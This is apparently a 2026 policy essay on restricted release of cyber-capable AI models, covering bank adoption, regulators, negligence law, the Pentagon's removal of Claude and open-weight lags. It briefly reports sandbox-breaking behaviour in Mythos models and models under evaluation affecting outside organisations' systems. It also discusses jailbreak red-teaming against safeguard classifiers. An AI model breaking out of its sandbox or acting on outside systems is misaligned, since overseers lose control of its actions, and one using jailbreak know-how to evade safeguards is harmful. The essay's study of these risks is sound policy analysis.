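Companies fix their own code faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7, an already public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. This is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. For those customers, control over their own code seems to have mattered more than access to the most capable model.

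By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model's 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, so fewer than 94% led to useful work. The other 31,590 candidates had not been through this review.

The model also overrated how serious flaws were. In May, reviewers agreed with only 62% of the high or critical ratings they checked. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Garrity also counted only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although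 its dashboard showed 421. He still thinks such tools are very valuable. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, he said something about the data was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview independently. In April the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network but failed completely against simulated industrial control systems. Anthropic reported that by late May it had become the first model to solve both of AISI's simulated attacks, so its weakness against industrial control systems may have been gone before the Glasswing expansion in June. AISI also cautioned that its simulations lacked defenses that real networks often have, such as staff who respond to intruders. The tests show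 that the model can attack a weakly defended network, but not how it would fare against a large bank.

These figures count what Anthropic and its partners set out to find, not harm from the trial. Even eight weeks without an incident at 50 organisations would rule out only very frequent incidents.

### What changed between 2 June and 9 June?

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards. It said that it and, as far as it knew, all other AI developers "have yet to develop" them. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the company's safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

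Anthropic had been improving its safeguards for months. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make them both strong and precise, but it probably gave up precision for strength in Fable 5, whose safeguards are deliberately broad. Separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones.

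Anthropic also described a more modest goal than preventing misuse. It thought nobody could completely rule out a *universal jailbreak*, a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards did not exist, so it aimed to make such methods slow and expensive enough that they could be detected before anyone used them widely.

The test results were good but not conclusive. Outside testers seeking a reward spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with one success every 333 hours, which a team of ten working full time could put in within about a week. Another tester found that Fable 5 refused every single-message request for help with an attack, even when the request used one of 30 known jailbreak techniques. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt, and criminals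 with a valuable target would have much longer.

The 2 June statement still gave outsiders a poor basis for planning, because an organisation that read it could reasonably have expected more than a week to prepare. Anthropic also set the condition for ending the restriction and then judged for itself that it had met it. This matters for vetted release because a company in a race has a reason to find its own safeguards adequate.

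Anthropic has since relaxed the blocking. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says protection is as strong as before. If the requests it now lets through are all harmless, the model has gained the precision that Anthropic lacked in June, but if some are harmful, this is the start of the drift that Vaughan described at NASA. Finding out which is true requires a count of the harmful requests that get through, because the number of blocked requests fits both explanations.

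### Did banks copy each other?

Several banks publicly discussed their access within about ten days of the launch. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, said AI was "our friend" while his firm tested Mythos Preview. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said in Axios' *Scoop* that his bank had early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The banks could not have known much about the rarer risks by then, so they adopted the models ahead of the evidence.

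That doesn't show that the banks copied each other. The heads of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had heard the same official warning on the same day, and JPMorganChase was a launch partner from the start. Anthropic also decided who could join, so the order in which firms gained access reflects Anthropic's priorities more than their own.

Reputation probably helps to explain why the banks talked about their access to the model. An analyst can easily find out whether a bank has the model, but not how many flaws the bank has fixed, so a chief executive who announces access looks prepared whatever the model finds. JPMorganChase's Jamie Dimon was gloomier, and said the model showed that "a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed".

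Demand soon spread beyond Wall Street. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, who said on 1 May that banks of all sizes were concerned about access. At the end of May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks had not yet worked out how to get access. The telecoms group BT became the first British member in June, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. This demand is consistent with organisations copying one another, but also with a shared fear of attackers.

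An information cascade seems unlikely among the partners, because they share findings and methods and so know more than who else joined. Anthropic wrote in May that Glasswing had already prompted many other organisations to scan their code with public models. If so, the pilot spread defensive use well beyond those with access to Mythos, to organisations that had much less information than the partners.

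The timing of applications since October would be a better test. If banks mostly applied soon after a direct competitor announced access, that would suggest they were copying competitors, whereas a common need would be more likely if they applied after an attack on a similar bank.

### What have officials endorsed?

The first official act was a meeting on 7 April, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to discuss Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not attend. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the meeting produced no rules, public statement or written record. The Treasury urged large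 banks to test their systems before such a model became public. Its technology staff also sought access, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its AI.

Later advice was public and more general. FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026) reported that in May, British financial authorities encouraged firms to consider automated, AI-enabled defences that could keep pace with AI-driven attacks. The Financial Conduct Authority then reviewed several firms' preparations and warned that the models might expose weaknesses in the firms' existing arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*.

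Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the world's largest economies. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, he called frontier AI one of the most significant emerging risks to financial stability (FStech, *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*). He also saw "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defense" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The board's advice was to get better at managing flaws, responding to attacks and recovering from them, and to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

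Researchers at central banks took a similar view. A July bulletin from the BIS examined how the models change the capabilities and incentives of attackers and defenders. It stressed that banks depend on long chains of software and outside suppliers, so one improvement in attackers' tools could affect many institutions. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, acknowledged in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that data on real-world use were limited. It still found broadly consistent evidence that the models could discover large numbers of flaws, many of them serious.

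This is a mild endorsement of defensive use. It leaves the choice of model to each bank and offers nothing like the capital relief that banks got for buying credit derivatives. Officials could withdraw most of it by changing their advice. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, though, that by October US regulators were asking banks whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and could control them. Banks now need an answer to that question, whether they take it as encouragement or as a warning.

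Vetted release has stronger official support. Anthropic planned its expansions of Mythos access in consultation with the US government, and on 26 June OpenAI got clearance for a "limited preview" of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that working with the government fitted the company's strategy but that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". A company that needs official clearance can't drop vetted release just because a rival has.

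### Could a bank be negligent without such a model?

Courts can turn a practice into a norm even if no regulator requires it. Thomas Vartanian, who runs the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, argues that banks will have to determine whether they need Mythos or something similar to show a legally sufficient level of care.

Shah sets out three ways in which the April meeting could matter in court after a serious breach:

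- Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must make a good-faith effort to monitor major risks and act on clear warnings. Shareholders could argue that a warning from Bessent and Powell was one.
- Public companies must disclose material cyber risks. Investors could ask why a bank's filings did not reflect what its chief executive had heard.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unreasonable security practices. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what a company knew, and those who attended knew more afterwards.

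No court has decided whether such a briefing creates these duties. Because there is no official record, both sides would have to argue from memory and press reports. Shah wants regulators, from now on, to write down what they tell banks.

American courts have sometimes required more precaution than was customary in an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although tugs did not generally carry radios. The judge, Learned Hand, later offered the rule of thumb that a precaution is reasonable to expect if it costs less than the probability of the harm it prevents multiplied by the size of that harm.

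Suppose a bank has a 2% chance each year of a breach costing $500 million. Using a restricted model to find flaws in its software, and fixing them, would cost $3 million a year and halve the chance. The expected saving of $5 million exceeds the cost, so by Hand's rule the bank should do it. But if faster patching and a public model would reduce the chance to 1.2% for $1 million, the restricted model would cost $2 million more and remove only another 0.2 percentage points, worth $1 million. The bank could then reasonably do without it.

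Hand's rule thus supports a duty to defend well, which may or may not require using a particular product. Vetted release weakens even that duty, because a bank can hardly be negligent for not using a model its supplier refused to provide. This excuse is weaker than it was in April, because any security team can now apply for access.

Advisers and suppliers are already encouraging the norm. Mark McCreary, the chief AI and information security officer at the law firm Fox Rothschild, says that companies investing in AI-augmented defence now are building the "evidentiary record" they will need later. The testing company Synack sells a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment", and its chief technology officer calls testing a customer's whole network "the baseline". Synack profits if customers agree, but a customer's lawyers may repeat the advice to protect their client, and it carries more weight coming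 from them than from an advertisement.

### How dependent are the partners?

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic gave Glasswing partners up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. If 50 organisations had shared the credits equally, each would have had $2 million. This looks like the introductory offer that Farrell and Klemperer would expect from a supplier competing for customers it can charge more later. So far, though, the price has fallen. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Work that would have used up $2 million in credits now costs $800,000.

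A company's patches also keep working after it stops using the model, whereas a company that leaves its cloud supplier has to replace everything at once. Suppose a company finds and fixes 500 old flaws in its first year with a model, and its programmers introduce 50 new ones every year. If it then drops the model, it keeps the 500 patches and has to find another way to catch the 50 new flaws each year.

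Partners become more dependent on the model as they use it for more tasks. By June, many were using it to write patches and to check new code before release. Anthropic also suggested using it to detect and respond to attacks and to rebuild old programs. A company that releases software only after the model has checked it will find it harder to stop using the model than one that ran a single scan.

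Anthropic offered security teams the tools it and its partners had developed, including instructions for common tasks, a system for running many scans at once and a program that identifies likely targets. These fit Claude best, but adapting written instructions to another model should take far less work than rewriting a bank's database. Cisco has published its own specification for others to copy, and BNY already tests models from two suppliers. Vetting is a less obvious obstacle to switching, since a customer has to pass the new supplier's checks before it can start.

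Integration with other products could matter more in the long run. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) offers government teams Mythos 5.2 inside Amazon's government cloud, where many already keep their systems. OpenAI works with security companies such as Cisco, SentinelOne and Snyk, which build its models into their own work. Their customers may come to rely on a model they didn't choose and may not know how to replace.

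As of December 2026, there is little evidence of lock-in. Eight months is a short time, and two large suppliers are competing for the same customers.

### Would organisations have adopted the models anyway?

Perhaps the partners adopted these models because attackers would soon have similar ones. If Anthropic was right to expect comparable models elsewhere within a year, waiting for years of safety evidence would have left old flaws in place for attackers to find. That delay could easily have done more harm than a defensive tool that sometimes makes mistakes.

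How much a head start helps depends on how many flaws defenders fix in time. Suppose attackers' models can find 30 serious flaws in a program. If defenders use their own model to find the same 30 and fix them all in time, attackers have none left to find. If defenders fix only 12% of them, the share of reported open-source flaws with a known patch, attackers can still find about 26.

Defenders' protection also depends on whether their models find the same flaws as the attackers'. If the attackers' 30 flaws are unrelated to the defenders' 30, fixing everything the defenders found removes only about nine of the attackers' and leaves 21. If every bank searches with the same model, they all miss the same 70 flaws in any software they share, so an attacker with a different model might break into many banks in the same way. Using several models would reduce this risk.

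Attacks in the autumn support the case for moving quickly. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, a widely available programming tool, to hack South Korean banks. An executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues' newsroom about worries that the financial system could suffer major damage within six months. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In other incidents in 2026, models under evaluation affected outside organisations' systems.

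But the National Cyber Security Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This is a stronger argument for quick patching and secure logins, which Anthropic also recommends, than for rushing to get a restricted model. The attacks also came months after the banks' decisions, so they can be evidence that the decisions were sensible but cannot explain why the banks made them.

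On balance, a common need explains the early adoption at least as well as copying does. The threat was real, and people who owned a lot of vulnerable software had good reason to look for flaws immediately. But a practice adopted to meet a real need can still become entrenched, so it is still necessary to plan for the possibility that it is a mistake.

### The case for faster access

Some experts think the trials spread too slowly. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) advocate *differential access*, a term they introduced in 2025 for shaping access to AI to give defenders the greatest possible advantage over attackers. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to develop and distribute vaccines but achieves little if nobody does so.

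They accept that restriction delays useful products, makes companies' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. IBM's Rob Thomas objected in April that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, and wanted the best tools to reach more than "the few with the cash and the headcount".

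Ee and Kraprayoon are most concerned about hospitals, water companies and ports, which run essential services but have small security teams. They propose a government programme that would choose which defenders to help first, pay for suitable tools and send engineers to install them. National laboratories would first test the tools on simulated control systems, and operators would keep control of critical decisions until the tools had proved reliable. One American health agency is already spending more than $40 million on finding and patching flaws in hospital systems.

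This is more cautious than it sounds, and it fits the evidence from open-source software, where maintainers have more reports than they can handle. A water company's only security engineer might be able to test and install ten patches a month. If a new model finds 400 flaws, patching them all would take more than three years. Hiring a second engineer would halve that time, whereas a better model would add more flaws to the list.

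## Can access to an AI model be withdrawn once institutions rely on it?

In 2026 the US government twice tried to stop people using Anthropic's models. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. This case is the better evidence about dependence, because the Pentagon had built a good deal of its work around Claude. In June his administration restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so tightly that Anthropic switched them off for everybody, which mainly shows how fast a supplier can cut off a model.

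### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how this use grew. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects. In June 2025 officials approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified data. A month later the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. This was only loosely a pilot, since integration was the aim from the start.

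Claude was the first AI model that the military allowed on its classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Each approval was a reasonable precaution, but it also made switching harder, because a rival needed similar approvals before it could replace Claude.

Developers then used the model to build AI agents that sift large amounts of data, and many wrote software with Claude Code. Parts of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on instructions and workflows built with Claude Code.

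### What the two sides disagreed about

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said that a supplier restricting a critical capability would insert itself into the chain of command and put troops at risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Anthropic also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI's abilities in mind.

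The Pentagon objected partly to its dependence on one model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that this reliance had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

Trump issued his order on 27 February, the day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

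The government did not base these actions on evidence that Claude had done harm during the trial. In his four-page justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour, and objected to the company's conduct in the talks and in the press. Lin found no record of anyone raising a supply chain concern about Anthropic before that week. Three days before the order, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The government's lawyers did point out that the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency seems to have accepted Anthropic's fix.

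The case therefore can't tell us whether bad results would lead an institution to stop using a model. It can show what stopping costs.

### How long removal took

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's models. Within hours of Trump's order, the General Services Administration said it was suspending them on an AI service it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The fast cut-off may still have disrupted work, as the health department was still asking staff on 2 March to find out what depended on Claude.

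The Pentagon's users had more to lose, and some resisted. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it. An official described people going back to Microsoft Excel to search data that Claude used to handle. One contractor expected recertifying systems for military use to take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

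Some of the delay was a bet that the ban would not last, as one federal agency's chief information officer admitted. Suppose moving a system costs $1 million at a steady pace and $1.5 million in a last-minute rush. A manager who waits pays nothing if the two sides settle and $1.5 million if they don't, so waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a settlement is above one in three. The bet had some basis, since on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. For this reason, users will probably be slow to carry out any reversal they expect to be temporary, even when the technical work is easy.

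Other parts of the military moved sooner. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would use Maven without Claude (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By late August the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and expected to finish by the end of September, according to BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*. On 10 September Michael again put the figure at about 90% and said the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The figure may have stayed the same because the estimates were rough or because the last tenth was the hardest to remove.

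The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). If so, the removal took just over seven months and finished up to five weeks late.

That is much faster than Saunders's 12 to 18 months, but he was estimating something different. The Pentagon removed Claude, which doesn't require a replacement that does everything Claude did. Someone who goes back to Excel complies with the order on the first day but may never get the lost function back. The six-month deadline also affected how long the removal took, since people tend to use the time they are given.

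Evidence about the replacements is mixed. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had a strong interest in the move looking like a success. An IT contractor had earlier complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. That comparison is better evidence of the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to email, than of differences between the models.

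### Winning in court did not restore the customer

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to fight in two courts. The results conflict:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin blocks Trump's order and the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refuses to pause the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism |
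| About 1 September | The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passes |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that when the court had refused to pause the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets its AI during a war. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s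 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will.

Even a complete legal victory for Anthropic would not bring Claude back. Lin ruled against the blacklisting, but she said plainly that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and her March order did not require it to keep using Claude. Switching costs once protected Anthropic, but Palantir and others have presumably rebuilt their software around other models by now, so they would have to pay for a second migration to return to Claude.

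### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June suspension was much shorter. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's general release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company therefore suspended both models for everyone.

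The administration acted on a fear that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, so this case too does not show how officials respond to recorded harm. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic had admitted at the launch that a universal jailbreak was possible. If that possibility alone justified withdrawal, no AI company could keep a highly capable model on sale, so the disagreement was over how much protection is enough.

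From 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Partners based abroad had to wait until it lifted the controls on 30 June. A British company that relies on an American model therefore takes a risk that its American competitors may not share.

Anthropic made several commitments as access returned:

- It will give the government new frontier models to test before release.
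- It will assign research teams to problems that the government considers important.
- It will work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and a shared plan for responding to one.

The suspension was reversed within three weeks, but these commitments remained in place. The attempt to withdraw two models ended up strengthening vetted release, because Anthropic has now promised government testing before a launch, which had been optional.

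The harm from the gap depended on how much customers relied on the models. Many customers could not have built anything essential on Fable 5 in three days, and the controls did not cover older Claude models or rival companies' products. The partners who had been using Mythos Preview since April had more experience to build on. Programmers who introduce 50 flaws a year would add two or three in 18 days. A company that only runs occasional scans can catch those flaws when access returns, but one that requires the model's approval for every software release has to stop releasing, release unchecked code or find another model the day access ends.

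The suspension is therefore weak evidence that withdrawal does little harm. A similar order in 2028, after institutions have spent two years building around one model, could do far more damage. An eighteen-day suspension would last nearly 30 times as long as Amazon's 2025 cloud failure.

### Who can switch a model off?

Anthropic could act on the day of the order because Fable 5 is a *hosted* model, which runs on computers that the supplier or its cloud partners control. The customer's software sends each request over the internet with a code identifying the account. Those computers check the code, run the model and send back an answer. The supplier can end access by refusing the requests, without visiting the customer, deleting anything or asking permission.

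The Pentagon's copies of Claude worked differently because Anthropic could not see the requests, alter the model or shut it down after supplying it to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The government had at first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but dropped the argument when the evidence contradicted it. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could end this use. They could have done so in a day if they had been willing to lose the work that depended on it, so the seven months reflect how much they wanted to keep that work.

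With either arrangement, a customer can often carry on with a substitute. For a simple task, such as summarising a document, a programmer may only need to send the request to another supplier and check that the answers are good enough. Replacing an agent's model takes longer because the agent's instructions, tools and tests are fitted to that model's behaviour. A classified system also needs new security approval. Changing cloud providers presents similar difficulties, but a bank that does so has to move its database too, whereas most of an AI model's instructions are text.

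The Pentagon had many substitutes for Claude in 2026. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting in February, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, Scientific American reported. OpenAI soon added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, after its chief executive came under heavy pressure, so changing suppliers did not remove the original disagreement. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that by April generals were calling small AI companies too. If Claude had been the only capable model, the Pentagon might have been unable to replace it in six months, or might never have given the order.

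### Open-weight models

No one can shut off an open-weight model for all its users, because each company runs its own copy. The copy keeps working even if the developer goes bankrupt or a government bans further downloads, which protects users from the sudden loss of access that Fable 5's customers suffered.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. On that estimate, the best open-weight models of mid-October could do roughly what the best closed models could do between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. The estimate may not hold for Mythos Preview if it was unusually far ahead of its rivals, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own forecast of 6 to 12 months.

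If the lag stays the same, an open-weight counterpart to Fable 5 would arrive between early December 2026 and early January 2027. Even a permanent ban on Fable 5 would therefore have kept that level of skill from the public for only about half a year. That delay would still help defenders, but much less than it could unless patching speeds up. At their recent pace, open-source maintainers would patch only about a seventh of their waiting reports in that time.

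Removing an open-weight model from the organisations that use it is a separate problem. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says the chairs called their use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

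This forecast comes from people who want companies to stop now, and their case is stronger if stopping later would be hard. The Pentagon's experience casts some doubt on it, because the Pentagon stopped using Claude sooner than a well-placed contractor would have guessed. An open-weight model is in one way easier to replace than a hosted one, because the old copy can keep running while engineers test the new model.

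But the Pentagon's secretary could order everyone to stop, and officials complied because, as one put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". No one has that authority over thousands of private companies, many of which may not even know which model is inside a product they bought. Finding every copy and persuading every owner could easily take years, even if each replacement took only a few months. The bar on federal contract work would speed this up by giving companies that sell to the government a reason to look.

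### Supplier, product, practice or capability?

The Pentagon's decision to give up a supplier is evidence against the idea that those in charge will never accept the losses that reversal brings, although they accepted them to win a dispute, not to prevent a harm that the trial had revealed. The government as a whole did not give up the supplier. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly starting to use Mythos Preview. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk. It probably did so because Mythos was too useful to refuse.

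In June, Anthropic withdrew two products in a single day. Few people had come to depend on them by then, and the government let them return before anyone had to adapt to their absence.

Neither attempt was aimed at the use of AI itself, which seems to have become more entrenched in the Pentagon. One official told Vincent about a new office rule that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Staff there now have to justify not using AI, and would have to whichever company supplied the model. To stop the practice, Hegseth would have had to forbid every supplier's models at once and accept that rival armies would keep theirs. He was instead asking for fewer restrictions on how the military could use AI.

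A cyber capability is even harder to withdraw. The government could take Fable 5 away from its users for 18 days because one company controlled it. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, an order to that company will still take the capability away from defenders who comply, but attackers will be able to run their own copy of the open-weight model.

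## How often do pilots take hold, and when are entrenched technologies reversed?

People have written about credit derivatives, facial recognition, cloud computing and cyber-capable models mainly because they spread. Hardly anyone writes the history of a scheme that three hospitals tried and dropped. Suppose 1,000 pilots begin, 200 spread, and ten become both harmful and hard to stop. A historian who studies only those ten will find entrenchment every time, although 99% of the pilots ended differently. Correcting for this requires lists that include pilots regardless of how they turned out, and a few such lists exist.

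### What happened to whole lists of pilots

One of the best studies of how often pilots take hold is *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023). It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists, mostly between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested new wording for letters and emails, for instance to people with unpaid fines. Two to six years later, the cities had adopted the tested wording in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

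The results of the trials hardly affected whether cities adopted the new wording. Cities adopted 25% of the wordings that seemed to backfire and 30% of those that clearly worked. It mattered much more whether the city was already sending that kind of letter. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they were, but in only six of the 52 where the trial had introduced a new letter. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. A city that sends a tax reminder every year will send one next year too, but somebody has to decide to repeat a letter that existed only for the trial.

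This is evidence against the first step of the claim, that pilots spread because they succeed. It also suggests that inertia hinders a new practice until it becomes part of a routine. A bank is probably more likely to keep an AI model if it adds the model to the checks it already runs on new software than if it sets up a separate project. But changing a letter is cheap and hardly anyone depends on it, so the 27% may be a poor guide to expensive technologies.

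Few pilots in Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, have gone nationwide. Since 2011 a government centre has tested 70 new ways of paying for or organising care under them, according to GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. By January 2025, 46 of the tests had finished and four schemes had gone nationwide, each after an actuary certified that it would save money. Three others also saved money in testing but were not expanded, partly because few organisations had taken part.

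These pilots had more influence than the number of nationwide expansions suggests, because officials built parts of some others into Medicare and tested revised versions of several more. Most of the schemes were voluntary, and organisations tended to join when they expected to earn a bonus and leave when they faced a loss. This made it harder for the government to save money, whereas Allcott's early sites made the results look better. In the 18 schemes with final evaluations, the share of participating organisations that dropped out ranged from zero to 78%.

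Chinese policy pilots took hold much more often. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policies that the central government tried out regionally between 1980 and 2020, and they report that 54% became national policy. The list leaves out local trials that the central government never backed, so the share for all Chinese pilots must be lower.

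The 54% also mixes two kinds of trial. In 31% of cases the government had published a timetable for national roll-out before the trial began, and 62% of those policies went national, compared with 36% of the rest. The 36% is closer to what we want to know, because those decisions were more likely to be still open. (The two rates average out at 44%, not 54%. Leaving out about 104 trials that were still running would raise the average to 53%, which probably explains most of the gap.)

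Unlike the American cities, the Chinese government responded to success, even when it had nothing to do with the policy. About 81% of the trials took place in areas richer than those left out, and local governments spent almost 5% more on the relevant services while a trial was running. A policy was more likely to be adopted nationally when a trial area received a windfall from land sales.

DellaVigna and colleagues also collect figures from other studies. Of 41 innovations that the US aid agency funded, 24% reached more than a million people. Companies did not obviously adopt what worked more often. Only 14% of 132 Pakistani football makers took up a more efficient production method, and none of ten sites of an American car-rental firm kept a pricing rule that researchers had tested there.

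| Pilots | Number | What counts as taking hold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and emails in US cities | 73 | The city adopts the wording | 27% |
| Medicare and Medicaid schemes | 46 finished | Expansion nationwide | 9% |
| Innovations funded by the US aid agency | 41 | Over a million people reached | 24% |
| Chinese government policies | 633 | National policy | 54% |

The definitions differ too much for an average of these shares to be meaningful. None of the four lists includes the cost of stopping. A pilot that never spreads can't become an industry norm, so each share is only an upper limit on how often pilots became norms in its own sample.

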